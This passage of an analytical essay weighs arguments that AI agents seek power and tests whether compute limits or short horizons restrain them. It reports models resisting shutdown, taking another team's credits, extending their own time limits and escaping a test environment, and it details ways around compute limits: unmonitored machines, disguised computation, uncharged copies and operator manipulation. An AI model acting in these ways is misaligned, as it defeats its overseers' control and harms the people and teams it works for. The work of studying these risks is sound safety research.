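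Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default. An outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

### How random should the desires be?

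Tarsney also uses random goals but finds more convergence, largely because he describes outcomes differently. On his account, survival adds options without removing any, because a surviving agent could still do nothing. Gallow includes in each outcome what the agent did to reach it, so surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, and a randomly chosen agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

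Tarsney's description seems closer to the agents people are likely to build. A chess robot wants to win games and probably doesn't care much about how it stays plugged in. Gallow's assumption that desires for different outcomes are independent is also doubtful, because an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably like a world with a million and one. Gallow is right, though, that some agents will care about how they achieve their goals. A robot that dislikes obstructing people may give up games to avoid doing so, and its intelligence doesn't rule this out.

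Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Such preferences would make individual agents harder to predict but would not clearly remove the overall tendency. He also shows that, whatever its goal, an agent will accept a sufficiently small chance of a bad outcome to gain power if the new position expands its options in every direction.

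A warning about power-seeking doesn't require a guarantee that it will happen. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This still leaves open whether one agent's power must come at the expense of others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza together, and each would give way if anyone else asked for a different topping. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza without depriving the others of it.

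### How much convergence would a catastrophe require?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that formal results of this kind are too weak to support arguments for catastrophe. Those arguments need what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A person can pursue power modestly, as Thorstad does in hoping to be paid every month, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Showing that agents prefer to keep their options open or avoid shutdown doesn't show that they would pursue these goals far enough to disempower humanity.

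*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-preservation, which an agent's other goals may outweigh. If guarding its plug lets the robot win eight games but obstructs a roboticist, which the robot dislikes as much as losing ten games, the robot should leave the plug alone.

The usual answer is that developers will fail to give their systems suitable goals. In 2026, Thorstad replied that small failures aren't enough for the argument, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The systems would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care about something else so much that it outweighs this concern. He notes that the known cases of learning the wrong goal involve fairly simple systems, such as an agent trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys instead. He also asked the language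 model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

Another objection, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, is that the arguments assume an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. Limited computation makes this combination less strange, because a bounded agent can be excellent at whatever its training rewarded and careless about everything else. But the same unevenness could also produce an agent that plays chess brilliantly and never thinks about power.

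Thorstad's most inventive objection is to arguments that count possible futures. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, which few reward functions favour. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, their theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. Designers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same concedes that counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

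This seems right, and it also weakens Gallow's assumption of independent desires. Real agents treat many outcomes as nearly equivalent, so a count of outcomes, or of the goals that favour them, depends on how finely the theorist divides the outcomes.

Thorstad also denies that the rearranged goals in these theorems show what an agent could easily have been like. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't pick his values from a list of rearrangements. How much this reassures us about machines depends on how well developers can control what training produces, and we can't determine that by counting possible goals.

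A defender can reasonably reply that Thorstad asks for too much. Carlsmith's version of the argument, which is Thorstad's main target, says that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in harmful ways, not that most intelligent agents would. If thousands of developers build capable agents, even a rare tendency could cause harm. Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who treats convergence as the whole argument, because the defender now has to show that at least one such system will have the wrong goals, the ability to succeed, and an opportunity.

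### When success is difficult

Carlsmith has himself argued that whether an agent has reason to seize power depends heavily on how easily it could do so. He considers how much the agent would value success, how satisfied it would be without trying, how strongly it objects to the means, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it would mind failing. If we treat these as quantities that can be added, the agent should try when

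$$p(S-I)+(1-p)F>B$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *S* is the value of success, *I* is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do, *F* is the value of a failed attempt, and *B* is the value of the best harmless alternative.

Suppose the robot could win 100 games if it took control of the building.

| Wins if it doesn't try | Wins after a failed attempt | Dislike of the means, in wins | Chance of success it needs |
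|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | 12 | Never worth trying |

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments hide these trade-offs by imagining an agent so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent can disregard the risk of failure and can probably find a way that it doesn't object to, so almost any advantage is enough to make it try. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its paperclips shows how small the advantage can be. But an agent already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made its one paperclip has almost nothing to gain, so even a 1 per cent chance that a takeover attempt would destroy the paperclip should deter it.

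The number of routes matters less to a bounded agent than to an ideal one. Suppose each route independently has a one in ten chance of being acceptable to the robot. With 50 routes, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 99.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for three routes. But if an acceptable route is worth eight games and examining each route takes the time of one game, the robot gains an average of 0.8 games for every game it gives up. It shouldn't examine any routes, however many there are.

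Limited computation can make an agent too cautious, but it can also make an agent attempt something it has no good reason to attempt. If the robot in the first row of the table thinks it has a 95 per cent chance but really has 60 per cent, it will try, and will average 60 wins instead of 90.

Carlsmith accepts that later systems might be capable enough for the classic picture to fit them. He still thinks the incentives of weaker systems matter a great deal, because people could use those systems to help make more powerful ones safe.

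### What AI agents do in tests

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten AI models would break rules to complete ordinary computer work. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running when its team's budget ran short, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to finish some analyses before its machine shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. Each task had eight versions, and every model tried each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

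The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate varied greatly across these six versions, depending on what the shortcut could achieve.

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful but forbidden | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with a vague rule instead of a ban | 14 |
| The same, with the official procedure blocked | 37 |
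| Shortcut useful and permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that usefulness mattered. The agents had permission in both, but they almost stopped using the shortcut when it no longer helped. A model that was just repeating a habit of grabbing credits or resisting shutdown should have done so about equally often in both rows.

Blocking the official procedure had the effect we would expect if agents search only when they need to, since a shortcut adds little while the official procedure works. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence of a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those 83 the agent had tried the official procedure first.

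These results don't establish that agents with different final goals converge on the same means. People assigned all the tasks, and in the blocked version the instruction to finish the task conflicted with the instruction to follow the rules. An agent that took the shortcut may have given too much weight to finishing the task, or it may have learned in training to try whatever tool remains when others fail, without working out why this would help. Earlier tests of shutdown resistance had a similar difficulty. Models often sabotaged a shutdown while solving maths problems, but a follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions.

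Differences in ability don't explain much of the variation either. The ten models together completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks when the official procedure was open. But two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When the budget task was blocked, one model transferred 500 credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

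The study also gives a reason to be cautious about Thorstad's appeal to what language models understand. In 69 of the 83 cases, the agent had opened the relevant rules before it broke them. The researchers retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to four runs, as did adding an approved way to report the obstacle. The agents may have known the rule but not considered it when they chose, as we would expect when attention is limited.

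Varying how long a model reasons could help to separate these explanations. More reasoning might increase a model's resistance to shutdown if it resists because it has worked out the consequences, but might reduce that resistance if it comes from a quick association. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible measure, which identifies self-preservation through logically inconsistent decisions to separate it from confounding features of the situation. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a model that reasons for longer may also be more likely to realise that it is being tested, which would give it another reason to behave well.

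The agents in *Instrumental Choices* could already reach the shortcuts with their tools, and the documents they read often pointed to those shortcuts, so the agents didn't need to find a long plan. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 showed that needing a long plan no longer reliably stops agents, but they too were pursuing a task that people had given them. We don't yet know how far agents would search for something that would help with any goal.

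## Would capping or pricing computation weaken these incentives?

The chess robot ignored plans of more than 15 steps because checking them took too much computing time. A designer might limit computation on purpose, hoping that a machine that thinks less will discover fewer reasons to protect itself or gather resources. The designer could set a hard cap on the machine's computation or add a penalty for each computation to its objective.

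### Two ways to stop at nine

Suppose evaluating an option no longer uses anything up, but the designer allows the agent only nine evaluations. The agent gets 0.90 on average, and a tenth evaluation would add 0.009. If the designer instead charges 0.01 per evaluation, an agent that fixes its number in advance also stops at nine, because a tenth would gain it less than the charge. It would still gain from doing the first nine somewhere the charge doesn't apply.

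*Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats caps and prices as equivalent. An agent that maximises expected utility without exceeding a given cost makes the same choice as one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,C$$

where *C* is the cost of deciding, as long as the price 1/*β* makes the agent use exactly what the cap would have allowed. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) calls this a shadow price, meaning what a little more of the limited resource would be worth. For the agent with nine evaluations, it is about 0.01.

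The right charge for computation depends on the problem. For example, the options' values might run up to 4 or 100 instead of 1 while the charge and the cap stay the same.

| Highest possible value | Evaluations by charged agent | Evaluations by capped agent | Charged agent's gain from unlimited free evaluation | Capped agent's gain from the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
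| 4 | 19 | 9 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 1.00 | 9.01 |

A fixed charge on computation restrains the agent least when the stakes are highest. This is a serious weakness, since the plans that worry people most have enormous payoffs. The cap holds however high the stakes are, but the agent's incentive to get around it grows in proportion to them. By contrast, an agent facing the charge never gains more than 1 by avoiding it, because it could always pay to evaluate all 100 options.

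### Getting round the limit

Capping or pricing computation to weaken some instrumental goals can strengthen others, because both give an agent reasons to save computation that it wouldn't have if computation were unlimited and free. For example, marks showing which options are above 0.5 are worth 0.05 to the capped agent, nearly as much as to the charged one. Advice, tidier surroundings and a computer that the designer isn't monitoring become more valuable for the same reason.

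Which effect is larger depends partly on how hard it is to find a way around the limit. The charged agent gains 0.18 per choice from free computation, so with ten choices left, it should pay for up to 180 evaluations of planning if the plan is sure to succeed. The capped agent can't plan for that long, and will miss any workaround that takes more than nine evaluations to find, even one that would gain it 9 per choice. But when a workaround is easy to find, such as another program that will answer questions, the cap is no better than the charge at stopping the agent from finding it.

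A cap that resets with every decision also limits an agent less than it appears to if the agent can keep notes. The agent can spread the 45 evaluations a plan requires over five decisions, which gives it a reason to protect its notes.

A limit on computation is most likely to weaken these incentives if it covers all the computation the agent can reach and the agent has too few choices left for evasion to be worth the effort. It is most likely to strengthen them when the agent has a long future and an easy substitute for its own thinking.

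Language models can often run programs instead of reasoning in text. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that for any limit on tokens, a model that can run programs can carry out methods that a model restricted to text cannot. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but describing each check in words would take millions. Their token count includes the tool's input and output but not the work the tool does in between, so a cap on tokens does not cap total computation.

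Metering tool use requires deciding which actions to count. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of how models manage a shared budget, counts tool actions that do problem-solving computation but not routine file operations. That is reasonable in a test, but an agent under a safety limit could have a reason to disguise computation as file operations.

The agent may also be able to change the limit. *danger ai scientist danger*, a commentary on Sakana AI's research agent, quotes the developers' report that when experiments ran past the time limit, the agent sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments. Nothing in the released code or instructions marked the limit as special, so the agent may have treated it like any other setting.

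### How AI models respond to limits

Penalising one kind of computation can move work to another. *AdaTIR* (2026) describes training models to use tools sparingly, which cut their tool calls by between 22 and 98 per cent. The models' reasoning without tools also improved, by 4.8 percentage points on one set of competition maths problems. Here the work moved from tools into the models' own reasoning, whereas a designer who limits reasoning would fear a shift from reasoning into tools.

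Thinking and tool use can also rise and fall together. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 tasks at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.4 made 1.4 times as many tool calls at the high setting as at the low one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.0 times as many, so limiting their reasoning might also reduce their tool use. But a reasoning setting doesn't charge the model for computation, so this is weak evidence about how an agent trying to avoid such a charge would behave.

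There is better evidence that a tight cap can make long deliberation pointless. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that a model answering directly within 256 tokens was right 87 per cent of the time. When told to reason first within 512 tokens, it left its reasoning unfinished and was right only 56 per cent of the time, even with half of the tokens reserved for the answer.

Prices on computation are hard to set. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) warns that tying reward directly to the number of tool calls teaches models to drop useful calls along with wasteful ones. *PixelThink* (2025) reports that a model trained with a gradual penalty for exceeding its token budget often used far fewer tokens than the budget allowed. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model didn't reliably keep to a budget stated in its instructions.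 The only training reward that fixed this was for finishing within 100 tokens of the target, and that reward gives a model as much reason to pad its thinking as to shorten it.

All these penalties applied during training, and a model trained with them may have learned only to be brief. Its brevity doesn't imply that it values saving computation or would look for ways to avoid a charge.

### Making mildness part of the goal

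An objective that penalizes computation has to take into account the agent's thinking as well as its actions. *Information Theory*, a paper connecting game theory with statistical physics, explains that one can't subtract the penalty from the value of each move, because the penalty depends on the calculation that produced the move. For example, two chess robots that make the same move after different amounts of thought should get different scores.

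A real machine's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on. AI researchers call such a machine an embedded agent, and its utility function can refer to what happens on its own chips. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, the AI researcher Megan Kinniment suggests using this to make agents milder, meaning that they search less hard for the very best plan. The danger with a strong optimiser is that it will find and exploit small mistakes in its stated goal. If the agent loses utility by thinking, it should stop at the first plan that is good enough, as the agent with 100 options does. (Kinniment derives the same threshold, 1 − √(2*c*), where *c* is the charge per evaluation.)

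This agent still maximises expected utility, so it may have less reason to rewrite how it chooses than one built to follow a satisficing rule. If any further computation would lower its expected utility, the agent might even switch itself off.

The charge will probably contain mistakes too. For example, it might not cover thinking that the agent hands to another machine. Kinniment suggests that the charge could itself make evasion less likely, because an agent that stops thinking early may never consider how to evade it.

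Suppose one of the 100 options is an escape of this kind, better than all the others, and the agent doesn't suspect it exists. An agent that evaluated every option would always choose the escape, but one that stops at the best threshold usually won't. The last column of the table assumes that each choice has a new set of options, including a new escape.

| Charge per evaluation | Threshold | Chance of choosing the escape | Chance of escaping within ten choices |
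|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.955 | 22% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 7% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.553 | 2% | 20% |

Kinniment acknowledges that if the chance of escape stays constant, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually. The process can also speed up, because an agent that reduces its charge from 0.1 to 0.01 becomes three times as likely to escape completely at the next choice. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly.

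The protection also depends on the agent not knowing that one of its options is an escape. If it knows, each evaluation has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding that option. Free computation is worth 0.13 per choice to an agent with the best threshold, so escaping is worth more than 1 if the agent expects to make eight more choices. At a charge of 0.01 per evaluation, it should then keep looking until it finds the escape. A capable agent could probably guess that its designers had left a gap somewhere, so I expect this protection to fail for the agents where it is most needed.

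One reader objected that the agent would build a copy of itself without the charge, since it loses utility only from its own thinking. Kinniment agreed that a charge would be very difficult to specify well, but replied that even a crude one might make the agent less likely to build the copy. Extending the charge to the copy's thinking is also difficult, because it should cover thinking the agent delegates but not all the thinking that people do in future. Another reader proposed charging for negentropy, roughly the physical order that computation uses up, instead of time or energy. This could cover computation on any machine, but the designer would still have to specify whose use counts.

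A practical charge on computation would probably also apply to carrying out a plan, so it would favour simple plans, whether or not they were safe. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to work in real agents, but is cautiously positive about exploring the idea.

### Limiting what the agent cares about

A designer could instead limit which consequences matter to the agent, without limiting its computation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. If the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. Any effect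 BoMAI had on the outside world would therefore come after its rewards were final, so gaining power there would not increase its reward.

The design needs the sealed room because BoMAI could otherwise get help from outside before the episode ended. It also needs the limit to one episode, since BoMAI could otherwise influence the world through the operator and benefit later. Power inside the room may still be useful. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, and it might threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be very dangerous, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

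BoMAI also has to learn that outside influence is useless. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, BoMAI's experience is equally consistent with its reward being what the operator types and with its reward being whatever number the memory ends up holding. If BoMAI believed its reward was the number in memory, it might trick the operator into having someone change that number later.

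To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each model's initial probability includes the factor

$$\beta^{\text{Space}}$$

where *β* is between 0 and 1 (and unrelated to the *β* in the price of computation), and Space is the memory the model needs. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one that keeps track of it throughout. They prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

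The proof assumes that BoMAI's candidate models include the true one, that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody tampers with the computer. As preliminary support for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful agents in ten simulated environments and found that those in larger environments generally had larger networks. They acknowledge that a proper test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. The theorem gives no guarantee about BoMAI's early episodes. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

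The memory penalty is a kind of computation penalty, but it affects BoMAI's beliefs rather than its objective. BoMAI therefore gains no reward by evading it, whereas an agent whose objective penalized computation would.

Faster hardware also affects an agent with a short horizon differently from one with limited computation. A chess robot that cares about all its future games may overlook its plug today but start guarding it once it has a better processor. A robot that cares only about the current game will never give up two games' worth of playing time to secure its plug for the next 100, however much computation it has. But it still has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it halfway through the game, and more computation would help it find a way.

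A limit on an agent's horizon fails if the agent cares about later episodes. Cohen and colleagues build the limit into the rule BoMAI uses to choose actions, but developers who train a model on short tasks limit only what the training rewards, and the model may still acquire longer-term goals.
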